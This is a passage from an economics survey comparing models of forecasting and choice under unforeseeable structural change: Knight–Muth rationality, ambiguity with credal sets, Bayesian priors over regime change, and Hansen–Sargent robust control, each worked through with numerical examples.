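To construct such a forecast, they replace all the future values of κ with one number φₜ from the interval I, which stands for the market's own assessment. They then solve the Phillips curve forward. The law of iterated expectations holds in this calculation, because nothing shifts within the imagined future. The expected output gap i periods ahead is ρⁱxₜ, so the forecast is

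Fₜ(πₜ₊₁) = φₜ(ρxₜ + βρ²xₜ + β²ρ³xₜ + …) = φₜρxₜ / (1 − βρ).

Next they check that this lies within the model's own range. Given next period's pass-through and next period's assessment, expected inflation is

ρxₜ[κₜ₊₁ + βρφₜ₊₁ / (1 − βρ)].

If κₜ₊₁ and φₜ₊₁ both take the lowest value in I, the forecast equals that of a market that assumes the lowest value, and likewise for the highest. Every φₜ in I therefore gives a forecast within the range between these two forecasts. If κ never changes, I shrinks to a single point, leaving only the ordinary rational forecast.

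For example, if β is 0.95, ρ is 0.8 and output is 3 per cent above its trend, the inflation forecast is 10φₜ per cent. If I runs from 0.05 to 0.30, any forecast from 0.5 to 3 per cent is rational.

Suppose the true pass-through is now 0.10. If the market expects it to stay there, it forecasts inflation of 1 per cent, and current inflation is 0.10 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.25 per cent. If worry raises φ to 0.20, the forecast becomes 2 per cent and current inflation rises to 2.2 per cent, although neither the output gap nor the pass-through has changed. Inflation has risen because of sentiment, even though everyone has been rational by the model's standard. Frydman and Tabor deliberately leave φ unexplained. In their view, an economist who can't know how the economy will change can't know how people will anticipate the change either.

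This standard of rationality is lenient. Suppose the market keeps φ at 0.20 for decades while κ stays at 0.10. Whenever output is 3 per cent above trend, the market forecasts 2 per cent inflation for the next period, but inflation averages 1.76 per cent. When output is 3 per cent below trend, the market errs by the same amount in the other direction. Anyone with the record could see the pattern. Under the hypothesis, these forecasts are still rational, because the market might be expecting a shift that hasn't come yet. That defence is reasonable after a year but poor after thirty, and the hypothesis provides no rule for deciding when to reject it. The 2022 version suggests that people might estimate the current parameters from past data. That would help, but the interval would still be the only constraint on their view of future shifts.

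The market in this model also faces no ambiguity when it forecasts, because at any moment it relies on the single distribution that φₜ implies. The credal set belongs to the economist, who can't say what κ will be or which φ the market will adopt.

### An investor with a credal set

In the 2021 share-price model, the investor does have a credal set. A company pays out a fixed fraction of its earnings xₜ as dividends, and earnings follow log xₜ = ρ log xₜ₋₁ + μₜ + εₜ. The parameter μₜ sets the level of earnings. Like κ, it changes without following any law but stays within a fixed interval.

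The investor chooses by maxmin, but the interval has to be wide enough to include rare crashes, so applying maxmin to all of it would mean always planning for a permanent slump. Frydman and colleagues therefore let the investor consider a narrower interval J around the current μₜ. A higher μ always means higher expected dividends, so the worst case is the bottom of J. The investor pays what an ordinary investor would pay if certain that μ would stay at that level forever.

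News about earnings and changes in mood can both move J. Suppose ρ is 0.9, utility is proportional to money, a year's delay reduces the value of a dividend by 5 per cent, and earnings start at the level that the worst case would sustain. If earnings then rise by 5 per cent but pessimism lowers the bottom of J by 0.01, the share price falls by about 5 per cent, because the investor expects the rise in earnings to fade, while a lower μ would reduce dividends permanently.

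Frydman and colleagues regard their distinctive prediction as being that the relationship between earnings and prices will shift in ways nobody can foresee. They assume only that optimism moves J up and pessimism moves it down, so the model doesn't predict which influence will be stronger. An economist can explain almost any price movement afterwards by choosing a suitable change in J.

### Productivity that looks random in the long run

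*Ambiguous Business Cycles* (Ilut and Schneider, 2012) offers the nearest rival to this approach. In its simplest model, the logarithm of next period's productivity is μₜ + uₜ₊₁, minus a constant. The shock u is ordinary risk. μ is a sequence of numbers that people don't know and that no probability law generates.

Ilut and Schneider restrict this sequence only in the long run. The frequencies of its values, and of patterns across several dates, must approach those of independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. A statistician with a very long record of productivity would therefore see pure random noise. People in the model know this too, but they can't infer today's μ from it, because a condition on long-run frequencies doesn't limit any finite stretch, and the first thousand values could all be negative.

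People deal with this by treating every value of μ from −aₜ to aₜ as possible and acting as if the worst, −aₜ, were true. The bound aₜ measures their lack of confidence and varies around an average according to a known law. When confidence drops, people act as if they had received bad news about productivity, even though productivity need not fall. If they respond strongly enough to a lower return on work, employment and output decline.

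Ilut and Schneider limit the width of the range of forecasts by requiring that even the two most extreme, a and −a, be the best available on a reasonable share of dates. If that share is 5 per cent, a can be at most about two standard deviations of μ. For example, if productivity has a standard deviation of 1 per cent and people attribute a quarter of its variance to μ, the standard deviation of μ is 0.5 per cent and the limit on a is about 1 per cent.

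Frydman and colleagues agree that ambiguity in this model never goes away. They object that the model excludes change in the long run, because a process whose frequencies settle down ends up resembling an unchanging one. In their own model, μ could stay near the top of its interval for a century and near the bottom for the next, and its average need never settle. The objection is correct, but it matters less for the people in the model than for the economist. The condition that frequencies settle down rules out no finite history, so people deciding how much to work next month are as ignorant as Frydman's investor. The economist, however, uses the condition to solve the model and to treat the variability in the data as a guide to how much ambiguity is reasonable.

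They also object to the assumption that aₜ follows a fixed law. Under this assumption, the way people turn productivity into worst-case expectations never changes unforeseeably, whereas in Frydman's model it does. Frydman and colleagues propose to settle this by checking whether the relationships between output and productivity, or between share prices and earnings, break, and whether a probability law can represent the breaks. We can use data to check whether the relationships break, but it is harder to check whether a probability law can represent the breaks because, as with the lawless machine, a fixed law could have produced the same record.

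### The interval that never changes

The Knight–Muth hypothesis itself relies on a permanent regularity, the fixed interval I, which the people in the model know. If no one can learn the next value of κ from data, it is hard to see how anyone could learn the limits on all its future values that way. Yet Frydman and colleagues suggest using estimates of past regimes to judge the width of the interval in the share-price model, which means inferring the future from the past.

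The 2022 version assumes that the persistence of inflation, the share of a departure that carries over to the next quarter, is at least 0 and less than 1. Frydman and Tabor's own estimate for the second and third quarters of 2020, at the start of the pandemic, is −1.65, with a standard error of 0.36. Two quarters provide little data for an estimate, but an economist who had relied on that range in 2019 would have had reason to doubt it within a year.

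Tabor replies that change can be unforeseeable without removing all regularities. If there were none, economic models would be useless, and the data do show long stable periods. This reply is sound as far as it goes, since without any limits on possible change, a maxmin agent might have no worst case to plan for, and almost no forecast would count as irrational. Some limits can also come from theory rather than past frequencies. An economist may believe that κ is positive because excess demand gives firms a reason to raise prices, whatever values κ has taken before.

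The best defence of using an interval is that it assumes less than the alternatives. A probability distribution over the same interval has the same limits and also assigns probabilities to the values inside them. A distribution with long tails avoids hard limits but requires specifying how likely the extreme values are. Anyone who doubts that the interval can be known should doubt these probabilities even more.

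This defends using an interval but not any particular one, and the wider the interval, the less the hypothesis rules out. In the inflation example, if the interval ran from 0.01 to 0.60, rational forecasts would range from 0.1 to 6 per cent, and few surveys of forecasters could contradict the model. Ilut and Schneider can tie the width of their interval to measured volatility only because they assume that long-run frequencies settle down, an assumption Frydman and colleagues refuse to make.

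## The view that a prior over change is enough

Frydman and his co-authors refuse to put probabilities on future shifts because no past data could justify them. Bayesians reply that an agent has to act on some view of the future, so it should choose the most sensible probabilities it can and revise them as data arrive. On this view, the agent puts a single prior on everything it doesn't know, including when the world will change and by how much, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The agent may always be uncertain, but it treats its uncertainty as risk, with a probability for each possibility.

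*Ignorance and Indifference* (2019) presents a bold version of this view. Its agents live in an economy where new gambles and regimes keep arising and some rare events have not happened yet. They still start from a single prior, chosen to express ignorance, and update it by Bayes' rule.

### A level that drifts

The simplest law of change is a random walk. A hidden level x takes a random step before each observation, and the agent sees only the level plus some noise:

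xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + wₜ  and  yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

The steps w and the noise v are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances q and r, which the agent knows. Suppose that just before an observation the agent's belief about the level is normal, with mean m and variance P. The observation y can differ from m because the estimate is wrong (variance P) or because of noise (variance r). Bayes' rule moves the estimate by the share of the total variance that comes from the estimate:

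new estimate = m + K(y − m), where K = P/(P + r).

The observation reduces the variance to (1 − K)P, which equals Pr/(P + r). The next step of the level then adds q.

If q is zero, nothing replaces the variance that each observation removes. If an agent starts with a variance of 1 and observes the level with a noise variance of 1, its variance falls to 0.09 after ten observations and 0.001 after a thousand. K falls in the same way, so the agent eventually almost ignores new data.

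If q is positive, the variance stops falling when each observation removes exactly as much as the next step adds. At that point P = Pr/(P + r) + q. Multiplying both sides by P + r gives P² − qP − qr = 0, and the positive solution is

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2.

With r = 1 and q = 0.01, P is about 0.105 and K is about 0.095. The agent that started with a variance of 1 reaches 0.13 after ten observations and stays close to 0.105 from about the thirtieth onwards. Each new observation reduces the weight of all earlier ones by about a tenth, so the latest ten make up 63 per cent of the estimate. The agent's memory therefore spans roughly ten observations, even if its record contains thousands. Drift causes this even though the variance of each step is only a hundredth of the noise variance.

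This agent copes well with the earlier example of a mean that jumps from 0 to 2. With K = 0.095, its mean squared error before the jump is 1.05, almost as low as that of the forecaster who always predicts 0. At the jump it does about as badly as that forecaster. Once it has seen eight observations from the new mean, it beats the forecaster who repeats the last observation, and its error then returns to 1.05. It does this despite assuming the wrong law of change, in which the mean moves in small steps rather than one large jump.

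For about twenty observations after the jump, the agent's errors mostly have the same sign. An economist who studies the record later will find this pattern, but it doesn't show that the agent was irrational. In their survey of such models, *Learning in Financial Markets*, Pastor and Veronesi (2009) credit Lewellen and Shanken with the general point that learning can make returns look predictable in hindsight even though no investor could have exploited the pattern at the time.

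A single prior also answers Hendry's objection to the law of iterated expectations. If the agent has one prior over the whole future, including any jumps, its forecast tomorrow will come from the same prior, updated on one more observation, so the law holds. This guarantees that the agent's forecasts are consistent with one another, but not that they are accurate.

Lasting uncertainty doesn't show that the world is changing. Nagel and Xu (2018) study an economy in which growth follows one fixed distribution, but people give new data a constant weight because their memories of older data fade. They never stop learning, and they remain uncertain about long-run growth.

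### Levels that jump

Many changes are sudden. The regime-switching model, also called a hidden Markov chain, assumes that the process is always in one of a few regimes and moves between them with fixed probabilities. The machine whose success rate is either 0.9 or 0.5, and switches with probability 0.05 before each attempt, is an example. If p is the agent's probability that the rate will be 0.9 at the coming attempt, then after the result it becomes

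p′ = [0.95 f₁ p + 0.05 f₂ (1 − p)] / [f₁ p + f₂ (1 − p)],

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities of that result when the rate is 0.9 and 0.5. The denominator and the terms without 0.95 and 0.05 are Bayes' rule for the attempt that has just taken place. The two numbers allow for a switch before the next one.

After a long run of successes, p levels off at about 0.89. One failure lowers it to 0.62 and a second to 0.27. The first failure also raises the variance of the agent's belief about the rate from 0.015 to 0.038. This cannot happen in the drifting-level model, where the variance follows the same path whatever the agent observes. Pastor and Veronesi draw the same distinction for dividend growth. Investors' uncertainty can rise again after surprising news if the growth rate shifts between hidden regimes, but not if it is constant or varies smoothly.

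Epstein and Schneider present falling confidence, and ambiguity that doesn't vanish, as effects of ambiguous signals. A single prior over regimes also produces falling confidence and uncertainty that doesn't vanish. An observer who sees only that an agent becomes less confident after a surprise, or never becomes certain, can't tell whether the agent treats its signals as ambiguous or has a single prior over regimes.

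The regime-switching model needs a list of regimes. Bayesian change-point detection does without one by assuming that each break leads to a new level, drawn from a known distribution. The agent tracks how long the present regime has lasted. Let wₜ(n) be its probability, just before observation t, that this regime has already produced n observations. Let fₙ(yₜ) be the probability density that it would give observation yₜ if it used only the last n observations, and let h be the chance of a break before any observation. Then

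wₜ₊₁(n + 1) = (1 − h) wₜ(n) fₙ(yₜ) / Σⱼ wₜ(j) fⱼ(yₜ),

and wₜ₊₁(0) = h. A regime length gains weight if the data from that stretch predicted the latest observation well.

For example, an agent has fifty readings that average 0, with a noise variance of 1, and is sure that they came from one regime. It assumes a 1 per cent chance of a break before each reading, and expects the level of a new regime to be normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. If the next reading is 3, the probability that a break has just occurred rises to 12 per cent. If the reading is 4, the probability rises to 79 per cent, and the agent's estimate of the level moves from 0 to about 3. The drifting-level agent with K = 0.095 would move its estimate only to 0.38. A prior that allows for jumps can therefore make an agent discard most of its record after one observation, but how readily depends on the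 chance and size of breaks it assumed.

### New regimes in a growing economy

*Structural Breaks in an Endogenous Growth Model* (Cogley and Jovanovic, 2020) applies recurrent breaks to a whole economy. Output is proportional to capital, but the output from each unit of capital and the cost of turning output into new capital both vary at random. Each period has a small probability of a break, which changes the parameters of these random shocks. People know when a break has happened, but they have to learn the new parameters from data.

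The new parameters θ′ come from a distribution π(θ′ | θ) that depends on the old parameters θ. People don't know θ exactly either, so they average over their belief b(θ) about it:

belief about θ′ after a break = ∫ π(θ′ | θ) b(θ) dθ.

Regimes need not repeat, as in Frydman and Tabor's inflation model, but a single prior covers them all. Cogley and Jovanovic say that their parameter uncertainty differs from Knight's because people in their model can still calculate a probability distribution for every variable.

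They then compare learning about a new regime with living through a period of larger shocks. In a second economy, people know the parameters, but the variance of the shocks starts high and declines, so that uncertainty about the next period matches that in the learning economy at every date. In the learning economy, people save more as a precaution, and after ten years output is permanently 2 per cent higher. The larger shocks in the second economy have very little effect on saving or growth. This is because a bad result in the learning economy also lowers people's expectations for many years ahead, which makes them feel poorer. The result supports the Bayesian position, since uncertainty about a changed world can make people cautious in a way that ordinary volatility doesn't, even if they are willing to rely on one distribution.

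The weak point is the assumption that people in the model know the law of breaks. Cogley and Jovanovic see one clear shift in American productivity since 1900, a surge in the 1940s that never reversed. They think the cost of investment may also have shifted in the 1990s, but they note that statistical tests for breaks have little power and are unlikely to settle the matter. One or two breaks in a century are far too few to estimate how often breaks occur and where they lead, so the prior has to come mainly from judgement.

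### Why the extremes depend on the prior

The prior matters most for rare, extreme outcomes. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers an agent that knows the mean of future consumption growth, μ, but not its standard deviation, s. If growth is normally distributed, an agent that knew s would assign extreme outcomes a probability that falls faster than exponentially with their distance from the mean. Because Weitzman's agent doesn't know s, it has to average over all possible values of s.

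Weitzman gives it a prior proportional to s⁻ᵏ, where a larger k puts less weight on large values of s. After n observations with sample variance ν, its probability density for the next value y is proportional to

[1 + (y − μ)² / (nν)]^(−(n + k)/2).

This is a Student-t distribution. Far from the mean, its density falls as a power of the distance, with exponent n + k. More data increase the exponent and soon make the middle of the distribution look normal, but with any finite amount of data the extreme tails still fall more slowly than exponentially.

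The fat tails imply, absurdly, that an agent with a standard utility function would give up any amount of consumption today for one guaranteed unit in the future. An extra unit is worth more the poorer the agent will be, and in Weitzman's model its value rises exponentially as growth becomes more negative. The probability of such growth falls fast enough to keep the expected value finite if the tails are normal, but not if they are Student-t. Weitzman avoids this result by limiting how bad a catastrophe can be, with a parameter similar to the value of a statistical life. Past data can't provide this limit, because they contain few catastrophes or none.

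In that model, s never changes. Weitzman's 2007 paper *Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles* deals with structural parameters that keep evolving. Old observations then become less relevant as new ones arrive, so the effective sample size stops growing. If each observation loses 5 per cent of its weight every period, even an endless record counts for only 20 observations. With n = 20 and k = 1, the chance of a fall of at least five estimated standard deviations is about 1 in 29,000. It would be about 1 in 3 million after 1,000 observations of a fixed s, and about 1 in 3.5 million if the agent knew s.

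The prior also does not wash out when the parameter evolves. The agent's initial guess about volatility loses influence over time, but in every period the agent again needs its prior over changes in volatility to judge what may have happened since the last observation. The agent can learn a good deal from the record about ordinary changes, but very little about the largest ones. Two agents with different priors can therefore give very different odds for a crash, even after seeing the same long record.

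Bakshi and Skoulakis (2010), in *Do subjective expectations explain asset pricing puzzles?*, build a version of the 2007 model with priors about volatility that they consider realistic, and all its quantities are finite. This removes the absurd infinite values, but it confirms how much depends on the prior, since switching from one reasonable-looking prior to another makes the values finite with the same data.

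### Aversion to not knowing the regime

Ju and Miao (2012), in *Ambiguity, Learning, and Asset Returns*, combine a known law of change with an aversion to uncertainty about which regime holds. Consumption growth depends on a hidden regime, boom or recession, that follows a Markov chain. The 2009 working-paper version uses estimates from American data for 1890 to 1994, in which growth averages 2.3 per cent a year in a boom and −6.8 per cent in a recession. People in the model know these averages and the probabilities of moving between regimes, and they work out the probability of a boom from past consumption by the same rule as for the switching machine.

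What is new is how people value the future. Within each regime they evaluate the possible outcomes as usual and reduce them to a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that they would consider just as good. Call these amounts c₁ for a boom and c₂ for a recession. People then combine them with a second function v:

value = v⁻¹( p v(c₁) + (1 − p) v(c₂) ), where v(x) = x^(1 − η) / (1 − η).

The parameter γ measures ordinary risk aversion, and η measures aversion to uncertainty about the regime. People treat this uncertainty like any other risk if the two are equal, and dislike it more if η is larger. As η grows without limit, the value approaches the lower of c₁ and c₂, as given by the maxmin rule.

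Ju and Miao set γ at 2 and η at 8.864. Suppose that c₁ is 100, c₂ is 90 and the regimes are equally likely. A person with γ = 2 and no extra aversion values this prospect at 94.7, whereas one with η = 8.864 values it at 93.9. The first person would also value it at 93.9 if they thought a recession had a 59 per cent chance, so the extra aversion has the same effect here as a pessimistic belief. In the full model, it accounts for most of the improvement in fit to average share returns. Bayesian learning alone changes those returns very little.

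This aversion continues to matter because the regime keeps changing. Gallant, Jahan-Parvar and Liu (2018), in *Does Smooth Ambiguity Matter for Asset Pricing?*, say that learning in the same model can't resolve people's ambiguity in the long run, but also that people know all the parameters of the process. These people could therefore weight the outcome probabilities in each regime by the probability of that regime and combine them into one distribution for next year's consumption. Ju and Miao call the uncertainty ambiguity because people in the model don't evaluate their prospects by that single distribution. Under the definitions used here, it is risk, because people have a distribution they trust and only dislike the uncertainty in one of its two stages more than in the other.

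Ju and Miao's thought experiment for checking η illustrates the difference. One urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls. The other holds either 100 black or 100 white, and the subject thinks the two equally likely. With η = 8.864 and a prize worth 1 per cent of the subject's wealth, the subject would give up 1.7 per cent of the expected prize to bet on the first urn instead of the second. Ju and Miao regard this as modest, because subjects in Ellsberg-type experiments typically give up 10 to 20 per cent. But a subject who thinks the two compositions equally likely has the same chance of winning from either urn. Ellsberg's subjects were not told any odds for the unknown urn, and a theory of ambiguity has to explain how people choose when they have no odds.

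### What a set of priors would add

Many Bayesians claim that an agent gains nothing by using a set of priors instead of one well-chosen prior. Some results suggest that a single prior can at least imitate a set. Choi (2021), in *Ambiguous State Dynamics, Learning, and Endogenous Long-Run Risk*, studies a maxmin agent that distrusts its model of the drift in a hidden state, and finds that it behaves as if it overestimated the state's volatility. In the drifting-level model, an agent can become more responsive in a similar way by assuming a larger q. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.04 raises K from 0.095 to 0.18 and shortens the agent's memory to five or six observations.

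A Bayesian model can also fail to imitate aversion to ambiguity. Chen, Ju and Miao (2013), in *Dynamic asset allocation with ambiguous return predictability*, consider an investor who doesn't know whether the dividend yield helps to predict share returns. Over much of the range they study, an ambiguity-averse investor chooses almost the same portfolio as a Bayesian with higher ordinary risk aversion. But their choices differ sharply when the dividend yield is high and returns are probably predictable. As the chance that returns are unpredictable rises from zero, the Bayesian gradually holds fewer shares, while the ambiguity-averse investor sells a large part of the holding when that chance is still small and then buys some of it back as the chance grows.

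The ambiguity-averse investor can value the loss from using the Bayesian strategy at more than 15 per cent of initial wealth. The two attitudes can therefore lead to very different choices, but the Bayesian has not necessarily chosen badly, because a Bayesian would not accept the standards used to measure that loss. The result is also only indirect evidence about sets of priors, because the ambiguity-averse investor has a single prior over two fixed models and dislikes relying on it.

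The two bets on the lawless machine, which the maxmin agent values at $50 and $10 just after a change, provide a cleaner test. A single prior can match either value, but not both, because its two probabilities must add up to one. A pessimistic prior can therefore imitate a set of priors in one decision but fail in another, where a different distribution is the worst case. Bayesians can reply that nobody should want to imitate an agent whose separate values for the two bets total $60, when together the bets pay a certain $100. The set still represents something that the single prior leaves out. If the agent believed that every rate from 0.5 to 0.9 was equally likely, its chance of success would be 0.7, the same as if it knew that the rate was exactly 0.7. It would bet the same way on the next result in both cases, although it would learn differently from the next few results.

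A Bayesian can represent this doubt by also putting a prior on the law of change. An agent that doesn't know q can learn it if q stays constant, because faster drift makes observations far apart in time differ more. If q may also change, the agent needs a law for those changes, and it may be unsure of that law too. At some level it has to assume a law that holds permanently, which is a stronger assumption than Frydman's fixed interval.

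*Ignorance and Indifference* proposes choosing the last prior by principle, so that it doesn't depend on how the agent describes the problem. In Weitzman's model, one such principle is that the unit of measurement should make no difference to decisions. This narrows the choice to priors proportional to s⁻ᵏ, but it doesn't determine k. For every k, the agent puts an infinite value on a guaranteed unit of future consumption.

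Epstein and Schneider's changing urns show the consequences of making the choice. After a very long series of draws that are 80 per cent black, a Bayesian who thinks that the administrators may share habits will pay nearly $80 for a $100 bet on black, whereas the maxmin agent will still pay only $40. If the administrators share habits, the maxmin agent turns down good bets indefinitely. If they don't, the next one may put in only one black ball, in which case the Bayesian has paid nearly $80 for a bet with a 40 per cent chance of winning.

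## The view that every model of change is only an approximation

A Bayesian eventually has to treat some law of change as true, which the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent refuse to do. Their agent has a model of the world but suspects that the model is wrong in ways the agent can't list, so it looks for decisions that turn out tolerably if the truth is near the model. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) borrows the method from control engineers, who had found that policies designed as if the model were correct sometimes performed much worse than they should.

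### A model and its neighbours

Suppose the agent's baseline model is xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + cwₜ₊₁, where x is the state of the world, u is the agent's action, and each shock w is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. A neighbouring model replaces wₜ₊₁ with wₜ₊₁ + hₜ, where the distortion hₜ shifts the mean of the next shock. The distortion may depend on everything that has happened so far, so it can represent a wrong coefficient, a missing variable or a change in the process.

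Relative entropy measures how far a neighbour is from the baseline. It is the average, computed under the neighbour, of the log of the ratio of the data's probability under the neighbour to its probability under the baseline. If the two differ only by a shift of h in the mean of a normal shock with variance 1, relative entropy is h²/2 per period, so a shift of 0.2 gives 0.02.

To find a robust decision, the agent imagines an opponent who chooses h to do the most harm. The opponent must face either a limit on total entropy or a penalty θ on each unit of it. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) show in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* that the two versions lead to the same behaviour when θ is set to match the limit.

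Suppose the agent's future value rises by s for each unit of the shock. The opponent minimises sh + θh²/2 by choosing the shift h = −s/θ, which lowers the agent's value by s²/(2θ) after allowing for the penalty. If θ is 5, the agent plans for a shift of −0.2 when s is 1 and −0.4 when s is 2, so the worst case depends on what the agent stands to lose. The same calculation guarantees that, whatever the true h, the effect on expected value is no worse than −s²/(2θ) − θh²/2.

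Hansen and Sargent try this on Laurence Ball's model of monetary policy, in which a central bank sets interest rates to keep inflation and output steady. The rule that is optimal for Ball's model does best if the model is right, but two robust rules do better once the shocks drift in harmful directions. Since these drifts come from the same imaginary opponent, the exercise doesn't show how often real economies drift that way.

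Under a technical condition, the robust rule is also the best rule for a Bayesian who is certain of one particular distorted model, but that model depends on the stakes.

### What a longer record can reveal

In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) calculate how often a statistician would pick the wrong model when choosing between the baseline and a nearby model with a constant distortion. After 200 periods, the error rate is 24 per cent for a distortion of 0.1, 7.9 per cent for 0.2 and 0.2 per cent for 0.4. Four times as much data makes a distortion of 0.1 as easy to detect as one of 0.2 was before, so any constant distortion can be detected eventually.

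A distortion that varies is much harder to detect than a constant one. If h is always 0.2, the average shock is two standard errors from zero after about 100 periods. If h switches between 0.2 and −0.2 with no pattern, the average stays at zero and the variance rises only from 1 to 1.04, an increase that takes about 5,000 periods to reach two standard errors. Even that figure assumes the statistician knows that the variance would be exactly 1 without the distortion. A statistician who worked out the size of the distortion would still not know its next sign.

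Hansen and Sargent's early papers give a different reason for lasting doubt. Anderson and Hansen's agent discounts the future, and the models it fears would take so long to rule out that it doesn't try to improve its own model. This is a reason to tolerate small errors, including constant ones, but it is a weaker reason for a more patient agent. Hansen and colleagues add that because they also discount entropy, a distortion can continue forever while its total discounted entropy stays finite. A finite record may not reveal such a distortion, even though an infinite one would.

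A stronger reason, which doesn't depend on impatience, is that h is free to vary. Even an agent that knew every past distortion could infer nothing about the next one, just as the lawless machine's record is no evidence about its next success rate.

### Named models and unnamed errors

A single baseline doesn't separate an agent's doubt about which of several theories is right from its suspicion that all of them are wrong. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2022) treats the two separately. Structured models are those the agent can specify, each with a few parameters that may vary over time within fixed limits. The agent has no probabilities for how the parameters vary. Unstructured models are departures that the agent can't specify and considers only because they are statistically close to a structured model.

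They illustrate this with consumption growth, which Hansen and Sargent (2019) had studied in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* from the viewpoint of an investor unsure how large and how persistent changes in growth are. In the baseline, half of any departure from normal growth fades in about 50 periods. Suppose the agent allows for persistence parameters whose distortion has a root-mean-square size of at most 0.05, and keeps the other parameters at their baseline values. With Hansen and Sargent's numbers, half the departure could then take anywhere from 29 to 85 periods to fade, and the rate of fading could vary over time within those limits.

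In discrete time, their criterion for valuing a plan amounts to

value = min over h of E_h Σ βᵗ [ u(cₜ) + (θ/2) · min over g in Gₜ of (hₜ − g)² ],

where β is the discount factor, u(cₜ) is the utility of consumption and Gₜ contains the distortions that the structured models allow at date t. The opponent can move freely within Gₜ but pays for going outside it. If θ is infinite, the rule is maxmin over the named models. If Gₜ contains only zero, it is the earlier rule with one baseline.

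The two doubts lower a plan's value at different rates as the agent's exposure s grows. Let G run from −0.1 to 0.1 and let θ be 5. If s is 1, ambiguity about the named models lowers the plan's value by 0.1, and fear of unnamed errors lowers it by another 0.1. If s is 2, these reductions are 0.2 and 0.4. If s is 0.1, they are 0.01 and 0.001. Fear of unnamed errors therefore hardly matters when the stakes are small, while ambiguity about the named models still does.

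### Consistent plans and the worlds they require

An agent that recalculates the worst case at each date may abandon its own plans. Suppose a machine will make two attempts at the same success rate, and the agent knows only that this rate is 0.4 or 0.6. A bet pays $100 if both attempts succeed or both fail. The chance of this is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 under either rate, so the agent values the bet at $52 and plans to refuse $45 for it. After the first attempt, the bet pays if the second repeats the result. The worst case is now a rate of 0.4 if the first attempt succeeded and 0.6 if it failed. Either way, the lowest chance of a repeat is 0.4, so the agent sells for $45.

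Epstein and Ji (2019) explain the reversal in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*. The worst-case prior can depend on which result is observed, whereas someone planning in advance evaluates the whole plan under a single prior.

Epstein and Schneider's (2003) remedy is to make the set of processes rectangular. A rectangular set has a menu of one-step-ahead distributions for each date and history, and any choice from one menu can be combined with any choice from the others. In the machine example, the agent has to add the missing combinations, including a rate of 0.4 after a success and 0.6 after a failure. The agent then values the bet at $40 from the start, sells at once and has no plan to abandon. Robust Markov decision processes, discussed in the next section, also often rely on rectangularity.

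But this agent believes that the rate is the same for both attempts, so it considers the added process impossible. It has accepted $45 for a bet worth $52 under every process it believes possible. Statisticians call such a choice inadmissible, meaning that another choice does at least as well in every case considered possible and better in some. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the processes an agent thinks possible from the larger set that represents its preferences. Hansen and Sargent find this distinction unsatisfying and apply a test from the statistician I. J. Good, who considered a worst-case rule reasonable only if the worst case is itself reasonable.

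The objection no longer applies if the rate can change between attempts without following any law. The rate could then be 0.4 after a success and 0.6 after a failure, and rectangularity describes what the agent believes. The same is true of the changing urns once the agent knows the coin ball, because no administrator's choice limits the next one's. Hansen and Sargent also accept a rectangular set for structured models whose parameters vary.

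Hansen and Sargent reject rectangular sets as a way to represent unnamed errors. Suppose the agent limits total entropy to 0.05, and consider an event with a 2.5 per cent chance in the baseline. An alternative model can cut this chance to 0.1 per cent using about 0.021 of the entropy, which leaves about 0.029 for whatever follows the event. Entropy after the event is weighted by the event's chance under the alternative, so the alternative can use about 29 units there, enough to move the mean of a normal variable by more than seven standard deviations. As the alternative cuts the chance towards zero, the entropy it can use after the event grows without limit. A rectangular set must also allow these extreme changes in combination with the event's original probability. With a limit of 0.05, entropy after the event becomes unbounded in this way for any event whose baseline chance is below 4.9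 per cent. In continuous time, the enlarged set excludes almost nothing, and Hansen and Sargent call the resulting decisions "implausibly cautious".

Penalizing entropy avoids the problem. Each of the opponent's distortions is penalized at the date it occurs, so the agent's later valuations agree with its earlier ones without any added models. If entropy is limited instead, the agent has to keep track of how much is left. Hansen and colleagues accept that this is a form of commitment, but point out that adopting a particular rectangular set is also one.

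### Learning which range holds

Robust agents in these early papers don't learn, but in *Learning and Asset Prices under Ambiguous Information* (Leippold, Trojani and Vanini, 2005) they learn up to a limit. Investors want to know how fast dividends grow on average. In an ordinary Bayesian model, growth is a constant from a short list, say 0 or 4 per cent a year. Here each figure is the centre of a range within which growth may move in any way, as long as h²/2 ≤ η at every moment. If dividends have a standard deviation of 5 per cent a year and η is 0.005, h can't exceed 0.1, so growth stays within half a percentage point of the centre.

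The investors try to learn which range growth is in, but not where it lies within that range. Once they are sure of the upper range, their credal set for growth still runs from 3.5 to 4.5 per cent, and under maxmin they plan for 3.5. They neglect little usable evidence by doing this, because even if growth were always 3.5 per cent, someone with 200 years of dividends would have a 24 per cent chance of mistaking it for 4, by the same calculation as before.

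Leippold and colleagues also simulate a Bayesian who trusts the list when true growth switches each year between two values that both lie strictly between the listed ones. The Bayesian can become nearly certain of either listed value. Leippold and colleagues call this convergence, but the log odds in their example have no lasting trend, so a long enough record would reverse the Bayesian's opinion.

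Their own investors can go wrong too, because they update on the worst case in each range. If the upper centre moves to 1.2 per cent, the ranges run from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 0.7 to 1.7, and the investors compare growth of −0.5 with growth of 0.7. If growth is always 0.4, which is in the lower range, 0.7 fits better than −0.5, and they become sure of the upper range. They then plan for 0.7 per cent, which is more than they will get. The investors are safe only if the gap between the ranges is wide enough.

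Epstein and Ji show that a small amount of ambiguity can stop a maxmin agent from paying for information about a fixed urn. In their example, the urn is either 37.5 or 62.5 per cent red, a winning bet pays 1, and sampling costs 0.01 per unit of time. If the agent puts the chance of a red majority between 48 and 52 per cent, it samples for about 0.6 units of time on average. If it puts the chance between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent, it doesn't sample at all. In a related problem of choosing between two hypotheses, the agent may stop sampling even when every Bayesian with a prior in its set would continue.

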